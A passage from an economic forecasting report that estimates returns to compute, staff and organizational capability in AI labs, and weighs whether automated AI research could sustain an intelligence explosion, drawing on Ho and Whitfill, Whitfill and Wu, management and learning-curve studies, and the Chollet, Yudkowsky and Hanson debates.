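For the second estimate, Ho and Whitfill used figures for OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year (a logarithmic growth rate of 1.3), staff 2.3-fold (0.85), and the training efficiency of language models threefold (1.1). They gave compute a weight of 0.67 and staff 0.33.

| Input | Growth per year | Weight | Contribution to research input |
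|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1.3 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Staff | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Both | | 1.00 | 1.15 |

The return to both inputs together is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. Counting only staff would give 1.1/0.85, or about 1.29, which is above the threshold instead of below it.

To find the return when compute is fixed, Ho and Whitfill assume that the two inputs combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, which economists often use for production:

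F = K^0.67 L^0.33

In this function, a 1 percent increase in labor always raises research input by 0.33 percent, however little compute each researcher has. Labor can therefore make up for a lack of compute, but with compute fixed, doubling research input takes about eight times as much labor. If AI systems supply the labor and their number rises in proportion to efficiency, a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises research input by only 0.33 percent, and the return is 0.33 × 0.96, or 0.32.

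Ho and Whitfill also divide their other estimates by three, which lowers the language-paper figure to about 0.63. This is right if the number of papers tracks staff and compute combined. If it tracks only staff, and compute grew faster than papers, dividing by three isn't enough. For OpenAI, getting from the staff-only ratio of 1.29 to 0.32 requires dividing by about four.

### Why compute gets two-thirds of the weight

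Each input's weight is its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues derive this rule by assuming that a lab minimizes the cost of its research. It shifts money between compute and staff until the last dollar spent on each produces the same amount of research. If the lab spends $67 million on compute and $33 million on staff, 1 percent more compute costs $670,000 and 1 percent more staff costs $330,000. The extra compute must produce about twice as much research as the extra staff, so its elasticity is about twice as large.

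Ho and Whitfill took the shares of salaries and compute from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, making compute 59 percent of the total. When they counted only research staff, included stock pay and used a broader definition of research spending, compute's share was about 75 percent. They used the midpoint. The return with compute fixed falls from 0.40 to 0.23 as compute's share rises across this range.

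An older projection suggests a higher share for compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI projected 2022 spending of $416 million on computing and data and $89 million on staff, which would put the share at 82 percent. But the computing figure includes the cost of serving customers and buying data, and the staff figure covers all employees.

Spending shares can mislead if a lab can't buy what it wants. A lab with more good openings than good applicants spends less on staff than it would like, so labor's share understates what another researcher would add. Cunningham and colleagues note that even when firms don't minimize costs, their spending shares show what they believe about the value of each input. Greenblatt judged labor's weight to be 0.6 instead of 0.33. With that weight and Ho and Whitfill's growth rates, the return to both inputs is 1.07 and the return with compute fixed is 0.64, twice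 Ho and Whitfill's figure.

The compute series also measures spending in dollars, so it does not account for the fall in chip prices. If prices fell at a rate of 0.3 a year, for example, compute grew at a rate of 1.6 a year, and the return to both inputs was 0.81.

The efficiency figure is even less certain. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates for language models ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold a year, when all kinds of software improvement are included. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the return to both inputs would be 2.0, but the return with compute fixed would still be only 0.66.

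### Who is in the headcount

OpenAI's staff count covers the whole company. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of public reports about the leading labs, aims to count full-time permanent employees and excludes part-time data contractors. Epoch AI warns that many people at OpenAI work in support roles that may not count as AI staff at Google, and that companies differ in what they outsource.

OpenAI became a large consumer business during the years that Ho and Whitfill studied, so sales and support staff may well have grown faster than research staff. If researchers fell from 70 to 50 percent of employees over three years, their number would have grown at about 0.74 a year instead of 0.85. The staff-only ratio would rise from 1.29 to 1.49, but the return to staff and compute together would rise only from 0.96 to 0.99, because staff have a third of the weight.

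Contractors could shift the estimate in the other direction. Labs pay outside workers to write and grade training examples, and better training data counts as software progress. If this work grew faster than the labs' own staff, the estimated return is too high. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what labs spend on data.

Newer headcounts broadly agree with the figure of 0.85. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch data in which total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, or 0.69 to 1.10 in log terms. Over that range, Ho and Whitfill's return to both inputs would lie between 1.00 and 0.89. Epoch now also keeps a daily archive of job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic, listed in its *Leading AI companies*. The archive might reveal changes in the mix of researchers and other staff, although postings record hiring plans rather than current staff.

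More recent compute figures vary more. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's data center capacity grew threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, a log growth rate of 1.10. Using capacity instead of spending raises the return to both inputs to 1.08. But capacity is measured in electrical power, and newer chips do more calculations per watt, so compute probably grew faster than capacity did.

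Headcount is also no longer a complete measure of labor. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. An estimate based on 2026 staff counts would miss the work these assistants do.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a new estimate that assumed efficiency, staff and experimental compute all triple each year. This gives a return of 1 however the weight is divided between staff and compute. They left out the compute that runs AI researchers because they thought its share of spending was probably still small.

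Cunningham and colleagues then asked how much AI would have to raise research productivity for progress to sustain its own acceleration today, while people still do part of the work. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. With a return of 1, each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, when the index had risen by about 16 points since early 2025. That works out to 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the benefit, but they expect the gain per point to keep rising.

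*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* deliberately leaves out experimental compute. Counting it would also lower the paper's estimate, from 1.07 to 0.80 with Ho and Whitfill's combined input growth of 1.15.

### Research done elsewhere

Both of Ho and Whitfill's input measures leave out outside research that contributed to language models. For example, the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses residual connections, which let information skip past a layer of the network. These connections owed a lot to computer vision research. Counting every vision paper would include that research, but also a great many papers that had no effect on language models. The OpenAI figures leave out all academic research.

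Ho and Whitfill think the true return may be higher than they measured, because academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than those at the labs. If outside research made up half of the relevant total and grew at 0.4 a year, average growth would be about 0.78 and the return 1.42. They acknowledge that the adjustment could be smaller, because methods invented outside the labs may not work on the largest models.

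This reasoning treats a university researcher as a substitute for a lab researcher. But labs also build on some outside work that they would not have produced themselves. Such work belongs in the equation as a separate input, and its growth adds to the total instead of lowering an average. With an exponent of 0.3 and the same growth of 0.4, outside research would add 0.12 to the 1.15, and the return to the lab's own inputs would fall to 0.87. The direction of the error therefore depends on how the lab uses what others discover.

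### Organizational capability as a third input

Organizational capability enters the same way. The following calculation is this reference's own. Let H raise research input with an exponent ω:

F = K^0.67 L^0.33 H^ω

The return to compute and staff with H held fixed is then 1.1/(1.15 + ωg_H). The table shows this return for several values of ω and of the growth of H. The numbers in parentheses are the returns when compute is fixed as well.

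| Exponent ω | H grows at 0.25 a year | H grows at 0.55 a year | H grows at 0.85 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 (0.31) | 0.91 (0.30) | 0.89 (0.29) |
| 0.3 | 0.90 (0.30) | 0.84 (0.28) | 0.78 (0.26) |
| 0.5 | 0.86 (0.28) | 0.77 (0.25) | 0.70 (0.23) |

In the most extreme case, organizational capability grew as fast as the staff and had an exponent of 0.5. It then contributed 0.43 a year to research input, compared with 0.28 from hiring and 0.87 from compute. Holding organizational capability constant lowers the return by 27 percent, from 0.96 to 0.70, while holding compute constant lowers the return by 67 percent. With an exponent of 0.5, organizational capability would have had to grow about a hundredfold every year to matter as much as compute.

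For this lab, compute is a much more serious omission than organization. A forecaster who has left out both should correct for compute first, since correcting for organization will rarely move the result across the threshold of 1. That correction matters more in the scenario where labs keep buying chips, because the starting point there is already 0.96.

AI systems might also build up the organization as human staff did. The return at fixed compute in the right-hand column, where H kept pace with staff, would then be (0.33 + ω) times the first number in each cell. The returns for the three exponents would be 0.38, 0.49 and 0.58, all below the threshold of 1. Davidson and Houlden count each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of AI labor. Their method would double these returns, and only the largest would exceed 1.

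### How far labor can replace compute

The figure of 0.32 depends on the Cobb-Douglas assumption that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. This elasticity measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which a firm raises its ratio of compute to labor when labor becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* works out what other values of σ would mean for fully automated research on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, abundant AI labor can eventually substitute for compute, and runaway growth requires only that r exceed 1. If σ is 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labor's weight, or about 3 with Ho and Whitfill's figures. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of compute caps research input, and progress could run away only if discoveries made later ones easier. In that case, human researchers could set off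 an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

The maximum speedup from adding AI labor can still be large. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a case equivalent to σ = 0.83, in which unlimited AI labor would speed up software progress about 30-fold.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 2014–2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. If labs minimize costs, σ is the slope of a line relating the logarithm of compute per employee to the logarithm of the wage divided by the price of compute.

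Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. They took wages from financial statements where these existed and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used the cost of renting the chips each lab was probably using. They had no data series for research compute, so they estimated the compute used to train each lab's models and assumed that research used a third as much, in every lab and every year. The ratio came from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

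Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the model. One uses the raw amount of research compute as the input. The other uses the number of experiments a lab can run at nearly the size of its largest model, so the same chips provide fewer experiments as models grow. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
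| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The main estimates contradict each other. Compute became much cheaper relative to labor, and labs bought far more of it per employee, which makes the two look like good substitutes. But a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to labor, and labs did not respond by running fewer experiments per employee to the extent that substitution would predict. In that version the two inputs look like perfect complements, with σ at zero. (A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the main estimate is well within the margin of error of zero.)

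Whitfill and Wu say that the results remain qualitatively similar in all their checks. However, calculating compute prices differently moves the first estimate from above 1 to 0.89, about one standard error below 1. The estimate for 2020 onward can't be distinguished from 1 either. So the evidence that labor can replace raw compute is weaker than 2.58 suggests.

The weakness of the experiments version is its assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. The model explains 98 percent of the variation in compute per employee, but this is weak evidence that it is accurate, because training compute is one of the explanatory variables and was also used to calculate compute per employee.

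Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions in the paper. They think the data for the raw-compute version are somewhat better, but note that if that version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the result. They also warn that the sample is small, that prices and purchases may influence each other, and that the model treats all labor as equally skilled.

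Evidence from outside the dataset is mixed too. In the discussion of his article, Davidson accepted a critic's argument that the ratio of labor to compute has varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit, though he thought the argument weaker for near-frontier experiments. This counts against strong complementarity between labor and raw compute. Henry Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports his University of Chicago team's finding that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to discover and test, which supports the experiments version.

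Better software may also reduce the computation that experiments need. If an improvement halves the computation needed both to run an experiment and to run an AI researcher, both inputs double on the same chips. The relevant return is then the full 0.96 instead of 0.32, whatever the value of σ. But a lab that uses all the freed computation to train a larger model can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. It would have to stop increasing the size of its models, at least for a while, to benefit.

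### Could differences between organizations explain the results?

Whitfill and Wu give each lab its own baseline, so lasting differences between labs, such as DeepMind always having better infrastructure than DeepSeek, would not affect their estimate of σ. Changes within a lab over time are harder to account for.

An improvement that makes staff and compute more productive in equal proportion doesn't affect the estimate either, because it gives the lab no reason to change its mix of the two. So even with perfect data on how labs choose that mix, researchers could not tell how much such improvements contributed to progress.

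The estimate of σ is biased when better organization raises the productivity of one input more than the other. Suppose a new experiment scheduler lets each researcher manage twice as many trials. If labor and compute are complements, the lab will want more compute per employee, even at unchanged prices. Because chips were getting cheaper over the same years, the extra purchases look like a response to price, and the regression overstates σ. With a true σ of 0.5, the measured value would be 1 if such tools raised researchers' productivity as fast as labor became more expensive relative to compute. To produce the main estimate of 2.58, productivity would have had to rise about four times as fast as the relative price of labor, so better tools are unlikely to explain that result on their own. Tools that save compute instead of researchers' time would make the regression understate σ.

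Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for rising labor productivity, which could distort the result, by using local wages for skilled workers as an instrument. The estimates barely changed. The correction helps only if local wages are unrelated to the labs' productivity. Wages rose and tools improved over the decade, so a shared upward trend could still distort the estimates. Comparing labs within the same year would remove trends common to all of them, but the labs face similar chip prices and there are only 27 observations, so little would be left to compare.

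By September 2026, Whitfill and Wu had joined Cunningham and colleagues in describing the findings on substitution as inconclusive. They would prefer an experiment in which a lab gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. Since that would be expensive, they suggest running it with AI labor instead of human labor, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Random assignment within one lab would also hold tools and management constant across teams, unlike the comparison between labs.

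## How large organizational capability is and how it transfers in firms

The figures for AI labs do not directly measure organizational capability. Economists have studied parts of it in textile weaving, aircraft assembly and patenting. Their results roughly indicate how strongly output responds to it and how much of it lasts.

The headcount-based estimate of 1.07 for AI labs would fall to the feedback threshold if better organization contributed only as much each year as adding about 6 percent more researchers.

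### Building a stock from past spending

Firms rarely sell their routines and know-how separately, so economists usually value them by what the firm spent to create them. *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth* (Griliches 1998, first published in 1979) applies this approach to research by modeling output as depending on labor, physical capital and a stock of research capital, a weighted sum of past research budgets. Because projects take time to pay off and rivals later copy or overtake them, Griliches expected the weights to peak three to five years after the spending and little of the private benefit to the firm to remain after about ten years.

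The elasticity of output with respect to this stock is the counterpart of η. Griliches preferred to estimate it from data on individual firms, because their research histories differ more than industry totals do. But these data measure only what each firm gains from its own spending. In his model, the elasticity for a whole industry is larger because firms also learn from each other. A comparison of AI labs would likewise miss the effect of open-source tools that all of them adopted at the same time.

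Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou, in *Organization Capital and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, used a similar method to measure what they call organization capital. They start from a company's overhead, the selling, general and administrative expenses that accountants cannot assign to a particular product. These include white-collar wages, training, consulting and information technology. Each year the stock O loses a fraction δ of its value and gains that year's overhead S, adjusted for inflation:

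O_t = (1 − δ)O_{t−1} + S_t

Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou set the depreciation rate, δ, at 15 percent, the rate that US government statisticians used for research capital in 2006. They calculate the starting stock by dividing the first year's overhead by the sum of δ and the average growth rate of overhead, which was 10 percent a year. A company with overhead of $10 million therefore starts with $40 million of organization capital and has $44 million a year later.

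With δ at 50 percent, the same company would start with $16.7 million and have $18.3 million a year later, also a rise of 10 percent. If spending grows steadily, the stock grows at the same rate whatever δ is. This is convenient because Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou's results hold for any δ between 10 and 50 percent, so they do little to narrow it down. But it also means the method largely assumes the growth rate of H. If a lab's overhead grows as fast as its staff, so does its measured organization capital, whether or not the money was well spent.

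The method also gives little weight to early work in a fast-growing lab. If overhead grows 2.3-fold a year, as OpenAI's staff did, the latest year's spending makes up nearly two-thirds of the stock, compared with less than a quarter at an average company in the sample. A training codebase that a few engineers wrote in the first year would add little to the measured stock, even if the whole lab still used it.

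Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou checked their measure of organization capital against other evidence. Among 250 US firms, those with more organization capital relative to their assets tended to score higher in interviews about management practices, although the relationship was only marginally significant. The firms with the most organization capital also spent 2.10 percent of their assets on information technology, compared with 1.17 percent for those with the least. The measure therefore seems to capture something about organization. But overhead also includes spending unrelated to organization, and accounting practices vary, so Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou ranked firms only against others in the same industry.

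### How strongly output responds

The elasticity can be estimated from income shares, because an input's share of income equals its elasticity if firms pay for each input according to what it adds. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou cite an estimate by Atkeson and Kehoe that the owners of organization capital receive 8 percent of manufacturing output. If labor receives about two-thirds, the elasticity for organization capital is roughly 12 percent of labor's. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou caution that such estimates are sensitive to the model used.

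Income can also be a poor guide to output. Griliches gives the example of an improved photographic film. If the inventor lets everyone make it, competition keeps the price down and measured productivity doesn't rise. If the inventor patents the same film and charges a monopoly price, measured productivity rises by 250 percent. Studies that count physical output or hours of work avoid this problem.

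A randomized experiment also avoids confusing good management with other advantages of successful firms. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues arranged free consulting for randomly chosen textile plants in India. The experiment ran from 2008 to 2010 and covered 28 plants in 17 firms, according to the follow-up study *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018). The consultants diagnosed problems at both the treated and control plants, but helped only the treated plants fix them, introducing practices such as daily quality meetings, formal monitoring and clearly defined roles.

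Productivity at the treated plants rose by 17 percent in the first year, and within three years their owners had opened more plants. An earlier working paper by Bloom and colleagues put the productivity gain at 11 percent. The Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, reports that quality defects fell by about a third, inventory fell by about a sixth and output rose by 9.4 percent. Annual profits rose by about $325,000, more than the roughly $250,000 the consulting would have cost at full price. The firms had not adopted these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information about them, and competition had not driven badly managed firms out of business.

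The experiment does not separate how much management improved from how strongly output responded, but the bias formula needs only the combined effect. A 17 percent gain is a logarithmic increase of 0.157. If better management raised AI researchers' productivity by the same proportion, it would have the same effect as 17 percent more staff. A lab that achieved this once in five years would gain about 0.03 a year. Lowering the estimate of 1.07 to the threshold would take twice that, or one such gain every two and a half years.

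The comparison with AI labs is loose. Managers of a weaving plant make a known product and can count the defects, whereas research managers have to decide which ideas deserve an expensive experiment, often without knowing for months whether they were right. The Indian plants also had a lot of room to improve because they weren't using standard practices. An established AI lab may have less, though a lab that has just grown from 50 people to 500 might have a similar amount.

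Firms also improve with practice. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* studied the labor hours that went into each of the 250 Lockheed L-1011 TriStar passenger jets built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took about a sixth as many hours as the first. A long-standing rule in aircraft manufacturing is that labor per plane falls by 20 percent each time cumulative production doubles, which means output per hour rises as cumulative production to the power 0.32. The first 112 TriStars imply a slightly higher exponent of about 0.38.

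If research experience had the same effect in a lab as production experience has in aircraft manufacturing, and grew as fast as the lab's staff, it would contribute about a third as much as staff growth. The estimate of 1.07 would then fall to about 0.81. This correction is probably too large, because aircraft workers become faster mainly by repeating the same tasks, whereas researchers try to avoid repeating an experiment. Benkard notes that in other industries, such as semiconductors, learning comes mostly from engineers adjusting the production process, which is closer to what a lab does when it refines its training runs. But many of those refinements are better algorithms, which the efficiency measure A already includes.

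### What fades and what carries over

After Lockheed's 112th TriStar, the labor needed for each plane began to rise. Annual production had swung between 4 and 42 planes, and Benkard attributes much of the rise in labor to lost experience. When Lockheed laid off workers during a downturn, it often could not rehire the same people. Seniority rules added to the loss of experience, because filling one vacancy could move as many as ten workers into unfamiliar jobs. The second peak in hours per plane came when production was high again, whereas keeping idle workers on the payroll should have made hours peak when production was lowest.

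Experience also carried over only partly to new versions of the plane. In 1978, Lockheed began building a TriStar with a shorter fuselage and fewer doors, and some of what workers had learned on earlier versions no longer applied. An AI lab could have a similar setback when it adopts a new model design or a different type of chip and has to rewrite code it had tuned for the old one.

Benkard could detect forgetting because production was so uneven. He notes that when production is smooth, the same data can fit either a 20 percent learning rate with no forgetting or a 25 percent learning rate with 5 percent forgetting. The same problem arises for a lab that grows steadily, so its record of progress is weak evidence of how much capability it would lose if it stopped hiring or replaced its staff.

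Firms also lose management practices over time. When Bloom and colleagues returned to the Indian firms nine years after the experiment, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. If the loss was steady, it was about 7 percent a year, roughly half the rate that Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou assume. The main reasons included managers leaving and directors having too little time. The treated plants still used far more of the practices than the control plants, and a gap in performance remained. The Innovation Growth Lab puts the long-run gain in looms per employee at 26.7 percent, although Bloom and colleagues found that neither the rise in looms nor the fall in workers was statistically significant.

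Among the Indian weaving firms, few practices spread from one firm to another, but many spread from the treated plants to other plants in the same firm. Those other plants eventually used about as many of the practices as the treated plants did. AI labs probably learn from each other more readily than the weaving firms did, since they hire each other's staff and use many of the same open-source tools.

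The most direct evidence about research comes from inventors whose collaborators died. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used US patent and tax records to identify 4,714 inventors who died at or before age 60. They matched each one to a living inventor with the same birth year and number of patent applications. They compared about 14,000 surviving co-inventors of the deceased inventors with about 13,000 co-inventors of the matched inventors. The two groups had followed similar paths before the deaths.

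Eight years after a collaborator's death, the surviving inventors earned 4 percent less than they otherwise would have. Their patent count, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15 percent lower. They produced about 9 percent fewer patents on average over all the years after the death. Patents without the deceased collaborator fell by only about 3 percent, so most of the loss came from work that the two would have done together. The effect was larger for pairs who had worked together for longer or more recently. Jaravel and colleagues conclude that inventors gradually learn how to work with each other and can't easily replace that experience.

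Other inventors at the same firm did not become less productive after the death, and they patented slightly more. The loss also occurred when one collaborator worked at a university and the other at a company. This kind of capability therefore belongs to the people who work together, who can be at different organizations. A lab may acquire some of it by hiring a whole team and may lose some by reorganizing its teams, even if nobody leaves.

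Team experience affects r differently from a shared codebase. New employees can all use the same code on their first day, but each of them has to build working relationships from the start. If staff grow at 0.86 a year, the rate behind the estimate of 1.07, and nobody leaves, at any time 58 percent of them will have joined within the past year. Teams in such a lab are inexperienced, but their experience does not decline over time, so it affects only the constant θ and leaves r unchanged. This changes when hiring slows and teams have more time to learn. Progress would then slow less than expected from the slower growth in staff, and an analyst would overestimate the return to adding researchers.

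Studies of scientists point to losses of a similar size. According to Jaravel and colleagues, earlier work found that life scientists published 8 percent less, adjusted for quality, after a star collaborator died. Among scientists who lost co-authors when the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists, physicists published 13 percent less and chemists 16.5 percent less. These studies measure the value of particular colleagues, but an AI lab's organizational capability also includes software that stays when people leave.

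### Values for an AI lab

The table applies these results to the estimate of 1.07. Each row depends on an assumed growth rate for the relevant capability, because the studies do not measure that rate for AI labs. The calculations are original to this report.

| Evidence | Assumed growth at the lab | Contribution per year, as staff growth | Return with organization frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventors' team experience | None, because hiring is steady | 0 | 1.07 |
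| Indian management gain | One such gain in five years | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| Organization's share of manufacturing output | As fast as staff | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Indian management gain | One such gain every year | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Aircraft learning curve | As fast as staff | 0.28 | 0.81 |

The income share and the aircraft data imply that η is between 12 and 38 percent of λ, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 if λ is 3/4. Both figures come from manufacturing, but they suggest that the earlier examples, which set η at half of λ or equal to it, used rather high values. H could plausibly grow at any rate from zero to the growth rate of staff, or faster in a young lab that is building its first serious tools. If H grew twice as fast as staff, even the aircraft exponent of 0.32 would lower the return to about 0.65.

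Counting organization only as extra staff may also understate its effect. The Indian plants reduced inventory as well as using labor better, and a good experiment scheduler similarly reduces the time chips sit idle. If a lab's organization made staff and compute equally more productive, at the rates in the two Indian rows, Ho and Whitfill's return for OpenAI would fall from 0.96 to between 0.84 and 0.93.

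This evidence cannot establish a single value for η or the growth of H. It can only indicate which estimates could fall to the threshold once organization is counted. If organization contributed at most about a third as much as staff growth, it could lower a headcount-based estimate of 1.3 that far, but not the computer vision estimate of 1.45.

A lab could measure part of the missing quantity by randomly assigning researchers to test the same new idea with either today's tools or those of three years ago. This is feasible because software teams usually keep old versions of their code. The difference in completion time would measure how much the newer tools had sped up research, but not how much the lab's management had.

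## What carries over when AI systems do the research

A lab that replaced its researchers with AI systems would keep its codebase, experiment scheduler and records, but lose whatever the researchers knew and had never written down. The historical return applies to such a lab only if its organizational capability (H) keeps growing along with the AI workforce. If the AI systems start with today's H and it then stops growing, research starts at a good pace, but the return falls to λ/β.

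### Reasons to expect transfer

AI systems would start work in an existing lab, and a thousand of them could use its codebase as easily as ten could. If one of them discovers why a certain kind of training run crashes, the lab can put the explanation in notes that every copy reads, or train the next model on it. Lockheed lost experience when it laid off aircraft workers, and the Indian weaving firms dropped good practices when managers left. AI systems do not resign, but a lab replaces all of them at once when it adopts a new model, so it has to keep what they learned in notes, code or training data.

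All of this raises the level of H on the first day. The argument for applying the historical return is instead that AI systems can write tools as well as use them, so H could grow with the workforce, as in the earlier model in which labor builds the organization.

In the game of Go, a machine rebuilt knowledge that people had accumulated over generations. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes this example in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Human players learn from a large store of recorded games and from stronger opponents. The program AlphaGo began with the recorded games. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with none, played against itself for three days and became far stronger than any person.

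Go has exact rules, and a computer can finish a game in moments, but an AI lab often cannot tell whether a training method works at large scale without paying for a large run. Yudkowsky expects the objection that Go is a special case, and replies that human civilization also had to teach itself because nobody else was there to do it. This is a fair argument that a system can in principle rebuild such knowledge, but it doesn't establish how long that would take, and civilization needed thousands of years.

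### Judgment, authority and outside relationships

Some of a lab's capability is not written down. A researcher who has watched many training runs fail may recognize trouble in an early result without being able to explain how. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* found that inventors were less productive for years after a close collaborator died. A lab that replaced whole teams would presumably lose this kind of capability too.

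Authority is harder to copy than skill. Someone at a lab has to decide which team gets the chips, when a model is ready for release and how much risk is acceptable. A lab can run ten thousand copies of an AI researcher, but they have only the authority that managers give them. If managers keep these decisions for themselves, the lab will make about the same number of them each week however many copies it runs.

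A lab also depends on people outside it, including chip suppliers, investors and the towns where it wants to build. Cunningham and colleagues note that labs fund most of their spending with outside investment, not revenue, so their budgets depend on what investors expect. They also cite an Economist report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Better research software would not have saved those projects. These relationships matter little in a forecast that holds hardware fixed, but a great deal in one that assumes labs keep buying chips.

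The human part of the organization does not have to grow for progress to accelerate, provided that the rest grows fast enough. Divide H into a part that AI labor can expand, such as code, and a part that stays fixed, such as managers' time, and let f be the fraction of the exponent η that belongs to the first part. Acceleration then requires

λ + fη > β

The headcount-based estimate of the return is 1.07. The aircraft learning curve implied that this would fall to 0.81 if the whole organization were frozen. To bring the return back up to 1, the part of the organization that still grows would have to account for nearly three-quarters of the organization's exponent. If organization matters less in AI software research than it did in aircraft assembly, the return with the organization frozen is closer to 1, and AI-built tools would have a smaller gap to close.

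### Chollet on bottlenecks

The condition just given assumes that more of one part can always make up for a shortage of the other. François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, denied this in his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). In the passages that MIRI's reply quotes, he argued that "intelligence is necessarily part of a broader system" that includes a body, an environment and a culture. As evidence, he cited children who grew up without human company and never acquired language.

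In the AI Podcast Clips interview *François Chollet*, Chollet accepted that recursive self-improvement is real and that people can speed up any problem-solving process. But he said that no system exists in isolation, so improving one part makes another part the bottleneck. This argument applies directly to a lab.

Suppose that in one research cycle, a researcher spends six days designing and coding an experiment, the experiment runs for three days, and the team waits one day for approval of the next step. An AI system that works 30 times as fast does the six days' work in about five hours. This shortens the cycle from 10 days to 4.2, making research 2.4 times as fast. If the lab also eliminates the wait, research becomes 3.1 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden's formula gives a speedup of 5.5 times for the same gain in thinking speed, because in a Cobb-Douglas function more thinking always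 compensates for some of the missing computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues model a version of this. They suppose that training an AI system involves two processes whose costs add up, and that AI systems can improve only one of them. If the two cost the same at first and AI makes that one 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency does not quite double. Further gains in the cheap process then have almost no effect. They call the result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI systems also begin to improve the other process.

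In his reply to Chollet's essay, Yudkowsky says he knows of no major writer who thinks a mind can solve problems independently of its surroundings. He also thinks it doesn't matter whether the intelligence belongs to an individual, since a hundred agents that behave coherently have the same effect as one. This concedes part of Chollet's argument, because the self-improving system may then be the whole lab, and the equation should include how the lab is organized.

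His third reply is that children's inability to develop alone does not show how much information they get from other people. Children have always grown up around others, so evolution had no reason to make them able to develop alone. Similarly, lab researchers who have always had an experiment scheduler would struggle without it, but this is poor evidence about how long a group of AI systems would need to write a new one.

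Chollet also argued that intelligence is always specialized, so a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky uses coin tosses to distinguish being unable to learn something from merely starting with the wrong expectations. One forecaster always gives heads a probability of 0.73. Another starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails, and gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), where M and N are the total heads and tails, including those starting counts. Its first forecast is therefore also 0.73. If the coin lands heads 7 percent of the time, the first forecaster never adapts, while the second lowers its forecast to about 0.13 after a thousand tosses.

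How quickly AI systems could rebuild a lab's judgment probably depends on the cost of the experiments that inform it. Suppose a lab's rule for approving experiments reflects a hundred past cases, all from a time when people did the research. AI systems running small experiments might collect a thousand new cases in a few days and revise the rule. Very large training runs, however, provide new cases perhaps a few times a year, and at that rate the old cases would outweigh the new ones for decades.

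### Hanson on distributed innovation

The economist Robin Hanson doubts, for a different reason, that one AI lab could get far ahead on its own. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reprints a passage from Hanson's book in which he argues against what he calls a local explosion. In that scenario, a small team finds a powerful new design for its AI system, and within days or months the system becomes better at innovation than the rest of the world combined.

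Several of Hanson's fifteen arguments against it concern where progress comes from. He writes that in sixty years of AI research, a system's overall design had only a modest effect on its performance. He also argues that brains, cities and economies work well because they contain many capable details, that humans outdid other primates mainly by sharing culture, and that a few geniuses do not account for most research progress. His essay *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* adds that innovation consists mostly of many small, fairly independent improvements, which is why its overall rate looks so steady.

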